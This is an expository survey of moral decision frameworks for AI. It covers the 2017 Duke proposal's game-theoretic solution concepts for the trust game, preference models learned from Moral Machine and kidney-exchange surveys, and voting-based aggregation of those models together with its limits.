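# Moral decision frameworks for AI that combine game theory, learned preferences and aggregated human judgments

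## The 2017 proposal and its use of game theory

Moral decision frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) are general procedures a machine could use to make choices that involve moral considerations. One family combines game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, with models learned from people's moral judgments. Five researchers at Duke University proposed this combination in 2017. A year later, another team used answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about unavoidable car crashes, to build a system that chooses by taking a vote among models of people's preferences. Such systems raise the philosophical question of whether a decision is justified because it follows from many people's judgments.

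Most AI research evaluates actions by their consequences. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns each possible outcome a number, weights it by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. The method is general, so a better planning algorithm helps in many applications at once. But it leads to moral judgments that most people reject, such as approving of a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to give the organs to five dying ones. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues at Duke (2017), starts from this problem and lists what a count of lives omits: the difference between doing harm and allowing it, the surgeon's intent, general rules such as the one against killing, the patient's rights, and the doctor's role.

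Conitzer and colleagues wanted a method that carries over from one domain to the next, as expected utility does. The obvious fallback is a separate set of ad hoc rules for each domain, such as self-driving cars or kidney exchanges, and they accepted that this might work in some domains. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and algorithms from AI research were already choosing who received which kidney.

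They use "moral dilemma" broadly, to mean any choice in which moral considerations bear on what to do. This includes deciding whether to repay a stranger's trust as well as tragic cases where every option is wrong. The options in a dilemma are called its alternatives. A feature is a recorded property of an alternative, such as the number of people harmed or the urgency of a patient's need.

The 2017 proposal describes two approaches to a general method. One extends game theory so that its recommendations on how to play account for betrayal, fairness and similar considerations. The other collects human judgments on many dilemmas, describes each dilemma by its features, and trains a model to predict the judgments. Where people disagree, each person's model could rank the alternatives, and a voting rule could combine the rankings to pick a winner.

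The game-theoretic and machine-learning approaches can also improve each other. A game-theoretic verdict ("wrong, because it betrays the other player") can be a feature in the learning model, alongside the number of people harmed. If the trained model shows that people's judgments depend on something the game-theoretic verdict ignores, theorists know what to add to their analysis. But using these verdicts as features requires someone to model each dilemma as a game, and some dilemmas lose their morally important part when modeled this way.

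### The trust game

The main example in the 2017 paper is an experiment that the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe devised in 1995. Player 1 receives $100. She may give any part of it to the experimenter, who triples that amount and passes it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part of what he receives to player 1. If she gives $50, he gets $150. If he then returns $75, both gain, since she ends with $125 and he ends with $75.

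Conitzer and colleagues draw a smaller version as a game tree, with a branch for each move and a pair of payoffs at the end of each path. Player 1 may give only multiples of $50 and player 2 may return only multiples of $100, so there are seven possible outcomes.

| Player 1 gives | Player 2 then holds | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
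| $50 | $150 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| $50 | $150 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $100 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $300 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

A solution concept is a rule that determines which moves count as the solution of a game. The standard one for a tree like this is backward induction, which starts from the last mover. If player 2 cares only about his own money, he returns nothing, however much he has. Player 1 foresees that she would lose any money she gave, whether $50 or $100, so she keeps it all. The solution is (100, 0), although three of the seven outcomes leave player 2 better off and player 1 no worse off.

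In the experiments, however, subjects generally gave money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues think many people feel that it is wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted you, and that people in the first role count on those in the second to feel this way. They doubt the common explanation for such gaps between theory and behaviour, that humans cannot carry out the full analysis in their heads, because this game is so simple.

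Making player 2 care about player 1's money does not fully capture the feeling, because it leaves out how the players reached their final sums. Game theory doesn't require players to be selfish, so an economist could define player 2's utility as his own money plus some weight *w* times player 1's money. This simple version fits badly because each dollar he returns costs him 1 and brings him *w*, so he returns nothing if *w* is below 1 and everything if it is above. A curved utility function would fix that problem, but would still ignore the past. Suppose a lottery, rather than player 1, had left her with $50 and him with $150. He could choose among the same final sums as before, so an altruist whose utility depends only on those sums would do the same in both cases. Yet a player 2 who keeps the $150 after a lottery has betrayed nobody. The behavioural economist Iris Bohnet, who developed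 the idea of "betrayal aversion" with Richard Zeckhauser, said in Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* that people care about how an outcome came to be as well as about the outcome.

To write the betrayal into the tree by hand, as a penalty at the end of each path on which player 2 keeps the money, one would need to know whether player 1's move was a favour and how large a favour it was. Every path records her move, but both of these depend on what she would have had without it, which one learns only by solving the game. Conitzer and colleagues therefore hold that the solving and the moral assessment have to be intertwined rather than done in sequence.

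Game theorists had modeled reciprocity before the 2017 proposal. In an interview reproduced in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016) for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the project, Conitzer said that game theory could easily model pure altruism but that the literature lacked a treatment of cases where "maybe you feel like you owe me something based on previous actions." He overstated the gap. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) had already adapted an earlier model of reciprocity, which ignored the order of moves, to games in which the order matters. It introduced its own solution concept and proved that a solution exists. However, it was intended to explain experimental findings about human motives, not to give a machine a rule.

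### Solving the game, changing the preferences, solving again

Conitzer had already worked on such a rule with Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain. In 2008 they published an "ethical" solution concept in Papadimitriou and Zhang's conference volume *Internet and Network Economics*. The concept starts from the ordinary backward-induction solution, then repeatedly re-solves the game assuming that the players can trust each other. They gave two algorithmic definitions of it, proved them equivalent, and provided a fast implementation of one.

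The 2017 paper states in words a rule for solving a game repeatedly. After each solution, the rule changes player 2's preferences so that he wants player 1 to get at least what she got in that solution, unless this conflicts with his getting at least what he got. The game is then solved again with the new preferences.

Working through the seven outcomes above by hand shows how trust builds up. The selfish solution is (100, 0), so in the next round player 2 wants player 1 to end with at least $100. If player 1 gives $50, player 2 now returns $100, because returning nothing would leave her with only $50. If she gives $100, he also returns $100, the least that restores her original $100. Giving nothing, $50 or $100 therefore leaves her with $100, $150 or $100 respectively, so she gives $50 and the solution moves to (150, 50).

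The floors are now higher, at $150 for her and $50 for him. If she gives the full $100, he returns $200, because returning $100 would leave her below her floor and returning $300 would leave him below his. Giving everything is therefore her best move, and the solution becomes (200, 100). A further round doesn't change it. The players' combined total is the largest the game allows, and each ends up with $100 more than under selfish play.

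This good result depends partly on the coarse denominations. If both players can move in whole dollars, then after the first round player 2 returns exactly what player 1 gave and keeps the other two thirds of the tripled sum. Player 1 ends with $100 whatever she gives, so she is indifferent, and the rule does not specify what she does. If she gives nothing, the process stops where it began, at (100, 0). If she gives everything, it stops at (100, 200), and player 2 keeps the whole gain. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, treats this kind of tie as a real difficulty, since a choice that makes no difference to one player may matter a great deal to another, whose response then affects the first. Megiddo's remedy is to break ties by looking at the other players' utilities, for instance by tit-for-tat, which answers like with like.

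The ethical solution concept therefore captures the moral idea that you should not leave someone worse off for having trusted you, but it barely constrains how the players share the gain. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (*Prior Independent Equilibria*, 2018) models the same trust game but pairs it with a second "social or conscience game", in which fairness requires the players to divide the gain equally. If player 1 gives $100 and it is tripled, the gain is $200, and an equal division leaves player 1 with $200 and player 2 with $100. The ethical solution concept reached this result only with coarse denominations. In the paired game, the amount player 1 sends depends on what sort of person she believes player 2 is.

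In their slides for the 2017 paper, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues describe a smaller example, a parking game, that avoids the problem of ties. Player 1 can wait, for payoffs of (3, 0), or move aside. If she moves aside, player 2 can steal her spot, for (0, 3), or drive past, for (4, 1). A selfish player 2 would steal, so player 1 waits, and both get less than if she had moved and he had driven past. Under the revised preferences, he owes her at least 3, so he drives past, and she can safely move.

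Whether people reason like this is an empirical question. According to Kumar, by September 2016 the team had an axiomatic justification for an ethical solution concept and a heuristic algorithm that seemed to compute solutions effectively. The team was also planning online experiments with variants of the trust game. It is somewhat unclear what these experiments would test, because the 2008 abstract presents the concept as a model of how people behave when they trust each other, while the aim of the 2017 paper is guidance on how a machine ought to behave. Data from human players bear directly on how people behave, but they bear on how a machine ought to behave only if one already thinks the players' behaviour is a good guide to what is right.

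### What the game tree leaves out

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain defined their concept for two players with perfect information, where each player can see the full state of the game, as in chess but not in poker. Traffic involves many more than two parties, and hospital staff seldom know everything about their patients. Extending the concept to such cases is a technical problem. Conitzer and colleagues worried more about a limitation of the game trees themselves.

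A runaway train is about to kill one innocent person, player 2. Player 1 can divert it to another track, where it will kill another innocent person, player 3. The slides put the payoffs at (0, −100, 0) for doing nothing and (0, 0, −100) for moving the train. The branches differ only in which of the two dies, because their labels ("do nothing", "move train") are not formally part of the game. A solution concept that uses only the tree therefore cannot rank one branch above the other without arbitrarily treating players 2 and 3 differently. Yet many people, including many philosophers, think that diverting the train is wrong and leaving it alone is not.

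As a small fix, Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one action at every decision point as "passive", so that a solution concept could treat harm from that action more leniently. Somebody still has to decide how much the label should count, for example whether it would be wrong to divert the train if five people stood on the first track. Somebody also has to decide which action is passive, which is easy for the train but harder for a car already steering itself at speed, where "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning.

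The label also does not help with the other dilemma that the slides attach to the same tree, in which a doctor can save either her own patient or someone else's. Many would say that her role gives her a special duty to her own patient, but the tree shows only that one of two people will die, and neither action is passive. Desert raises a similar difficulty. A concept like the 2008 one may account for a player deserving worse treatment because of an earlier move in the game, but if the reason lies outside the game, such as a past criminal conviction, the representation needs another addition. Each addition is reasonable, but a tree with labels for passivity, roles, relationships and desert begins to resemble the list of morally relevant features that the learning route starts from.

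### Other formal models of moral choice

The later paper *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) studies Kantian equilibria, in which each player chooses the action that would be best if everyone took it, rather than the best response to the others' moves. The economist John Roemer connected this idea with Kant's demand that one act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An ordinary player defects because defecting yields more whatever the other does, but a Kantian player compares only the outcomes in which both act alike, so she prefers 2 to 1 and cooperates.

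The same test can require a random choice. Suppose twenty people may each enter their name for a prize, and a person wins only if nobody else enters. Nobody wins if everyone enters or if no one does. If each person enters with probability *p*, each has a *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ chance of winning, which is highest, at just under 2 percent, when *p* = 1/20.

Istrate acknowledges several problems with the approach. Finding the best such random strategy is NP-hard even for two players in a symmetric game, so no known method solves every case efficiently. When several actions pass the test equally well, players who pick different ones may do badly. With *k* players and *r* equally good actions, the loss from miscoordination can reach a factor of *r*^(*k*−1). The philosopher Jon Elster has objected that the reasoning is a form of magical thinking, since one player's choice does not cause another's. The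 meaning of "the same action" is also clear only when the players are in the same position. In the trust game, one player decides whether to give and the other whether to return, so they have no common action to universalise. Istrate suspects that no general and practically useful version of the concept exists, and offers narrower, computable ones instead. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped game theory would supply the 2017 paper's domain-independent method.

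Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, had a more modest aim, to define a dilemma in formal logic. On their definition, a player, or a group acting together, faces a dilemma between several statements if they cannot avoid knowingly deciding which of them comes true. They treat "faces a dilemma between" as a logical operator, like "necessarily" in other logics, and give a complete set of axioms for it in games with perfect information, with limits on how much an agent must sacrifice. They also prove that this operator cannot be defined in terms of an earlier one for blameworthiness. The person at the railway switch faces a dilemma between "player 2 dies" and "player 3 dies". A machine could use such a logic to recognise that it is in a dilemma, but it would need something else to resolve it.

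*Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (2017), from the same year as the Duke paper, comes closest of all this work to combining the two routes. It proposes estimating a "Kantian value" for each player from how people behave in trust-game experiments, adding it to the payoffs, and letting an AI system solve the resulting game. Human data would supply the moral quantity, and game theory would determine the decision. The proposal is a worked example on paper, and it fixes the moral quantity before solving the game, an order that Conitzer and colleagues rejected for betrayal. A value measured in one trust game may not carry over to a game with different stakes or a different history.

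Later work building on the 2017 paper has mostly developed its other half rather than its game theory. In a later talk, *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer traced the idea of letting models of people vote through systems that other groups built in 2018 and 2019, and through his own group's work on kidney exchange. A talk on social choice would be expected to focus on voting, so this selection is weak evidence about what happened to the game-theoretic half. But those systems have a practical advantage over everything in this section because they need no game tree, only a list of features and people willing to answer questions about them.

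## Learning a person's moral preferences from their answers

A preference model is a formula, fitted to a person's answers, that predicts how that person would rank any alternatives, including ones they never saw. It differs from both a moral theory, which is an account of what is right and why, and the person's considered view, which is what they would hold after thinking the matter over. If someone tends to save athletes over unfit people without noticing, an accurate model will reproduce the habit, even if the person would disown it on reflection.

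To build such a model, researchers first describe each alternative by its features. They then ask the person for pairwise comparisons, or choices between two alternatives. Finally, they compute the weight vector that best fits the answers. Each number in this vector measures how much one feature counts for or against an alternative. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues did this for visitors to the Moral Machine in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) and presented the resulting system at a conference in 2018.

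### From choices to weights

They used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which goes back to a 1927 paper on comparative judgment. Write *x* for an alternative's list of features and *β* for the weight vector. The product *β*·*x* multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The model assumes that the person's utility for *x* at the moment of choosing is *β*·*x* plus random noise from a normal distribution. The noise on each alternative has variance ½, so the difference between two alternatives has variance 1, and the chance that the person chooses *x* over *z* is

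P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β*·(*x* − *z*)).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It gives 50 percent when the two weighted sums are equal and approaches 100 percent as the sum for *x* grows relative to the other.

Suppose a person's weights, invented for this example, are +0.5 for each person spared and −0.8 if those spared were crossing illegally. A car can spare either two pedestrians who are crossing illegally or one passenger. Sparing the pedestrians scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, and sparing the passenger scores 0.5. The model ranks the passenger first, but the gap is small, so the chance that this person chooses the pedestrians is Φ(0.2 − 0.5) = Φ(−0.3), or about 38 percent. With three pedestrians, their score rises to 0.7 and the chance to about 58 percent.

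Maximum likelihood estimation finds the weights that make the person's answers most probable. For *n* comparisons in which the person chose *x*ⱼ over *z*ⱼ, it maximises the sum of log Φ(*β*·(*x*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ)). If the person in the example did choose the two pedestrians, this answer pushes the estimate towards a higher weight per life or a smaller penalty for illegal crossing. The function is concave, so a computer searching for its maximum can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the overall one. This made it practical to fit a separate model for each of more than a million people.

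The weights are scaled relative to the noise in the person's choices. Doubling every weight leaves the rankings unchanged but makes the choices more predictable. Large weights therefore indicate that the person chooses consistently, but not necessarily that they care a great deal.

### How many answers a model needs

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each session has 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes in which different characters die. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. They described each outcome by 23 features: whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of 20 types (such as pregnant woman, male executive or dog), and how many there were in total.

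With only 14 answers for 23 weights, some weight vector usually agrees with every answer the person gave. Scaling that vector up makes every answer more probable, however large it already is, so the likelihood has no maximum unless the fitting procedure limits the size of the weights. The 23rd feature adds a smaller problem because it is the sum of the 20 character features. Raising its weight by 0.1 and lowering each of the 20 character weights by 0.1 changes no prediction, so no number of answers could determine all 23 weights separately.

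Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters whose true weights they knew to see how much data the method needs. They generated comparisons from those weights, fitted a model to each voter's comparisons, and applied a voting rule to the 20 fitted models to choose among five alternatives. They counted a success when the true weights gave the same winner.

| Features | Correct winner after 30 comparisons per voter | After 100 comparisons per voter |
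|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These figures measure how often the group's choice was correct, and errors in individual models partly cancel in a group. At 30 comparisons and 10 features, accuracy rose from 84.3 percent with 20 voters to 89.3 percent with 40. A group of 1.3 million should cancel far more error, which is the main defence of using so little data per person. But the simulated voters followed the Thurstone-Mosteller model exactly, so the test shows how much data the method needs if people choose this way, not whether they do. Nobody could run the same test on the real visitors, because nobody knows their true weights.

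Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, learned more from each answer by assuming that the weights of people in one group, such as a country, come from a common normal distribution. They estimated that distribution together with each person's own weights. When someone has answered only a few questions, the estimate of their weights starts at the group's average and moves away from it as their answers require. The distribution also records how weights are correlated. If people who value infants highly tend to value pregnant women highly too, an answer about one helps estimate the weight of the other. They also replaced the character types with 18 features that are more abstract and shared by several types, such as "female", "old" and "doctor".

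They tested this on 10,000 Moral Machine visitors, fitting the model to each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. The pooled model's predictions kept improving as the group grew from 4 to 128 people, while those of a model that treated each person in isolation did not. Pooling works less well for people with unusual views, because after eight answers the model's estimate of their preferences still depends heavily on the rest of the group.

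### Kidneys and donated food

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) worked on kidney exchanges, which the 2017 proposal had used as an example. They first asked 100 online workers which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age was most often named as something to consider, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given age as an example. Aspects of health that people can control, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions in favour, and general health had 44.

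They then reduced each of the three to two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and 289 new workers judged every pair. Freedman and colleagues fitted one score *p* per type for the whole group, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which a worker prefers type *i* to type *j* with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The young, healthy, light drinker got a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.236. A worker picked at random would thus prefer the first to the second about 81 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that saving the first is four times as important, because most workers could prefer the first even if they all thought the difference was slight.

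For this reason they used the scores only to break ties among the matchings that give the largest possible number of transplants. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the algorithm without scores matched about 62 percent of every type. With the scores, it matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured, and almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. When they replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, the results barely changed. The survey therefore only had to get the order of eight types right, which is much easier than estimating 23 weights per person.

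The second project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes donated food on to hundreds of organisations such as food pantries. In its method, the people affected by an algorithm build models of their own views, and the models vote on their behalf, in this case on how to trade equity against efficiency. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and employees of the nonprofit took part, and many answered up to 100 comparisons. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both systems, the models predicted individual comparisons with roughly 90 percent accuracy. These participants knew the work and had a stake in the result, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate a model built from a passing visitor's 14 answers would be.

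### What the questions leave out

A model can predict people's answers well and still misrepresent what they think is right, if the questions distort those answers. The Moral Machine's dilemmas have several features that might cause such distortion.

The visitors were people who came across the website and chose to answer, so having 1.3 million of them doesn't make the sample representative. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that some visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, and expected much of this noise to cancel when they combined the models. Averaging cancels independent errors but doesn't remove a bias that most visitors share.

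Choosing the features is also a moral choice, and the researchers made it before anyone answered. Noothigattu and colleagues asked whether gender and profession should have any part in deciding who lives. If gender varies in the dataset, the fitted model will give it some weight. Freedman and colleagues reduced this problem by letting participants propose the attributes, and most of their subjects did not consider race an acceptable one. The features are also too coarse. The dilemmas describe outcomes as certain, with no probabilities or degrees of harm, while a real car would usually have to choose between risks. The answers don't show how a person would weigh a 10 percent chance of killing a pedestrian against a 60 percent chance of injuring a passenger.

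Visitors also had no way to say that two groups should count equally. Bigman and Gray argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that this forced choice produced the apparent wish to save women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. When they let people ask for equal treatment, many did. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the new format had its own bias, because it described the equal option in favourable language. They pointed out that when Bigman and Gray used less favourable wording in their second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions.

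Both criticisms seem right, and together they weaken the method more than either does alone, because people's answers depend on both the options offered and their wording. Adding an "equal" button would not solve the problem. Norbert Paulo, Bigman and others later argued that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways. One person might want the car to toss a coin, and another to save the larger group, whoever is in it.

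A weight vector can represent indifference to gender by giving men and women the same weight, but that indifference is hard to learn from a person's answers. Someone who thinks gender is irrelevant must still choose when a question contrasts men with women, and if a session has only one or two such questions, the fitted model will count an arbitrary click as a preference. Over many people, arbitrary clicks cancel out if they are random, but not if indifferent people fall back on the same habit, such as leaving the car on its course.

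### Whether people give the same answer twice

Fitting a model to one session of answers also assumes that the person would answer in much the same way next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), including several members of the original Duke team, tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, with 60 cases per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the cases appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The analysis covered people who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

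Stability here is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that favored the patient they chose more often. Someone answering at random would score about 60 percent. In the second study, stability was at least 99 percent on three cases where almost everyone agreed and between 86 and 88 percent on three controversial cases. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer on any repeated case.

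People were more likely to change their answer to a case when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because on the controversial cases people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. Kim and colleagues had seen a related pattern in Moral Machine data, where 1,727 American visitors took longest over the dilemmas that were hardest to predict with the researchers' model.

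This is consistent with the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which people waver when two alternatives score about the same. Boerstler and colleagues also made the stronger claim that people change their way of deciding from one session to the next. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of pairs, and models of two different people did so for about 74 percent. For an imaginary chooser who applied a fixed rule, which they used as a benchmark, the figure was about 88 percent. The gap between 80 and 88 percent is weaker evidence of changing rules than it seems, because the imaginary chooser made no random errors, and a person with constant weights who made some would also fall short of 88 percent.

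The small gap between 80 and 74 percent is harder to dismiss. It means that a model built from one of a person's sessions predicts another of their sessions only slightly better than a stranger's model does. Individual models are still useful. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used kidney choices gathered over two weeks, found that they outperformed group-level models on two datasets. But people's answers are least reliable in close cases, which are the most informative about where they draw the line.

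### Whether people reason by adding up weights

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets rules for kidney allocation, and explained their choices for three pairs of patients. Many said they could best describe their thinking as giving patients' features priority weights and adding them up, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

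When judging the cases, however, 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many; one reasoned that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. A linear model can't represent this, because it must give the second child the same weight as the first. Others let one feature change the importance of another, counting dependents only if the patient was young. Four people changed their minds about what was relevant while explaining themselves, and six were unsure of their judgments. These people may have been forming their preferences during the interview, which was meant to record preferences they already had.

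Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent such habits. It first converts each feature into a score, using a curve learned from the person's answers. The curve can be straight, flatten out or jump at a threshold, and it can depend on the value of another feature. The model then adds up the scores and compares the totals, much as the older models do. They derived this form from a few assumptions about choice, such as that the order in which someone sees two options doesn't matter.

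On the Boerstler data, the two-stage model predicted 90 percent of held-out answers in both studies. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, predicted 90 and 89 percent. The two-stage model's main benefit was therefore the patterns visible in its fitted curves. For one participant, the curves showed that a patient's first dependent mattered far more than a second, and that extra years of life counted only when the patient had no dependents. The linear model missed both patterns but was nearly as accurate for that participant, at 76 percent compared with 78 percent for the two-stage model.

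High accuracy is thus poor evidence that a model has captured someone's reasons. This matters most when a system has to decide cases outside the range of the survey. A linear model fitted to patients with zero, one or two dependents will give a patient with six a very large advantage, while the person it represents might give that patient none. The two-stage curves are easier for that person to inspect and correct, but they are not proven descriptions of anyone's thinking either. Cousins and colleagues could check them against a known procedure only for simulated decision-makers. In those tests, the curves recovered the thresholds the researchers had built in.

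All of these models need someone to choose the features, whereas language models can read a case described in ordinary words. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models' choices with human judgments in simplified kidney dilemmas, including when people and models declined to decide. Further training on human answers brought the models closer to people's choices and made them decline to decide more often, but still often in the wrong cases. Models have advanced since mid-2025, so this result may not hold for newer ones. The paper suggests training a model to match the distribution of people's answers instead of predicting a single answer, an approach that would apply equally to the simpler models.

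## Combining many people's preferences into one decision

After fitting a model to each visitor, Noothigattu and colleagues had 1.3 million weight vectors, which can favor different actions. Before any dilemma arises, their system averages these vectors feature by feature into a single summary model. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the summary model's weights to score each alternative and picks the one with the highest score. The averaging is done in advance because a car with failed brakes has only a split second to act, too little time to evaluate every visitor's model. The designers intended the system only for dilemmas that can't be avoided by technical means and that the law doesn't settle.

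Although nobody votes in this procedure, the paper calls it a "voting-based system" because of a theorem that the top-scoring alternative would also win a vote under almost any voting rule.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The choice of rule usually matters a great deal. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three alternatives.

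| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It drops the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B wins.

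Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the summary model avoids this problem. The model includes random noise, so it produces different rankings with different probabilities. They treat these probabilities as shares of an electorate, so a ranking that comes up 20 percent of the time counts as the ranking of 20 percent of voters. In this electorate, *a* swap-dominates *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. With a third alternative *c*, for example, *a*-*c*-*b* must be at least as common as *b*-*c*-*a*.

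The main theorem covers every voting rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike, and never penalises an alternative for gaining support. Under these rules, the alternative with the highest score in the summary model wins or ties for first. These rules include Borda count; plurality, which counts only first places; and Copeland, which counts how many rivals an alternative beats head to head. The theorem does not cover instant runoff, because gaining support can make an alternative lose.

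The proof first shows that *a* swap-dominates *b* if *a* scores at least as high as *b* and both utilities carry independent noise of the same size. This holds because, for any two utility values, *a* is at least as likely to get the larger and *b* the smaller as the reverse.

Suppose that a rule of the required kind made *b* a winner and *a* a loser. Wherever a ranking with *a* above *b* is more common than its swapped version, take the surplus voters and exchange *a* and *b* on their ballots. Each exchange raises *b* and lowers *a*, so *b* still wins and *a* still loses. But the new electorate is the old one with the names *a* and *b* exchanged, so a rule that treats alternatives alike must now make *a* win. This contradiction shows that *a* wins whenever *b* does. Since the rule must return a winner, the top-scoring alternative must be among the winners.

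They also proved that the choice is stable under Borda and Copeland, meaning that a winner still wins if other alternatives drop out. This matters for a self-driving car, because a blocked lane shouldn't change the choice between two other lanes. Swap dominance alone does not guarantee stability for every voting rule. In a counterexample with plurality, *a* and *b* tie with 45 percent of first places each while *c* is available, but *a* wins by 55 to 45 once *c* is gone.

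### What averaging loses

The voting rules give the same result because the population has been reduced to one average voter. Every ranking in the summary electorate is a noisy copy of that voter's preferences, so there are no opposing blocs or circular majorities for the rules to treat differently. The theorem does not show that the rules would give the same result if applied to the 1.3 million separate models.

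The summary model and the separate models can produce different winners with only three voters. Suppose *a*'s score minus *b*'s is +1 for two voters and −3 for the third. The average is −1/3, so only Φ(−1/3), or 37 percent, of the summary model's imaginary electorate prefers *a*, and *b* wins. Under the separate models, the three voters prefer *a* with probabilities of 84, 84 and 0.1 percent, so *a* gets about 56 percent of the vote and wins.

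Whether *b* is the better choice depends on what the −3 means. If the third person would suffer three times as much from the wrong decision, a vote ignores something important. But a large score may only mean that the person chose consistently, in which case averaging gives more influence to people whose answers are easier to predict. Some of this influence may come from a technical setting that limits the size of the weights during fitting.

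Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred a summary model that reproduced the average of the voters' rankings, but they had no straightforward way to compute one. They matched the voters' average utilities instead, and proved that averaging the weight vectors does this best. To test how much this substitution changed the decisions, they repeatedly drew a random voter and a ranking from that voter's model, then applied Borda count to the rankings. On 3,000 test cases, the summary model picked the same winner as Borda count 98.2 percent of the time with two alternatives and 95.1 percent with ten.

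These figures measure the summary's agreement with the voters' fitted models, not with the voters themselves or with what is right. If a visitor's 14 answers misrepresent that visitor's views, the error affects both the summary and the fitted model, so the test cannot detect it. A high average is also weak evidence of agreement on the dilemmas that divide people most, because the summary and the vote will nearly always match where most people lean the same way. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020), two of whom had helped design the 2018 system, wrote in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the summary step came "with possibly significant loss to accuracy".

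### Minorities and strategic answers

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how a minority fares when a system averages people's weight vectors. It assumes that there are two groups, that members of the same group have identical preferences, and that everyone reports their weight vector directly. It also assumes that all vectors have the same length and that the difference between two alternatives is equally likely to point in any direction. Under these assumptions, two vectors lead to different choices in a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so vectors at right angles lead to different choices in half of all cases.

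The minority wins a disputed case only when the average vector gives a different answer from the majority's vector. Its share of the disputed cases is therefore the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. This share shrinks as the groups disagree more. With a 30 percent minority at right angles to the majority, the average lies about 23 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority wins 23/90, or about 26 percent, of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees, the two groups' weights largely cancel, so the average lies only 19 degrees from the majority's vector and the minority wins about 13 percent.

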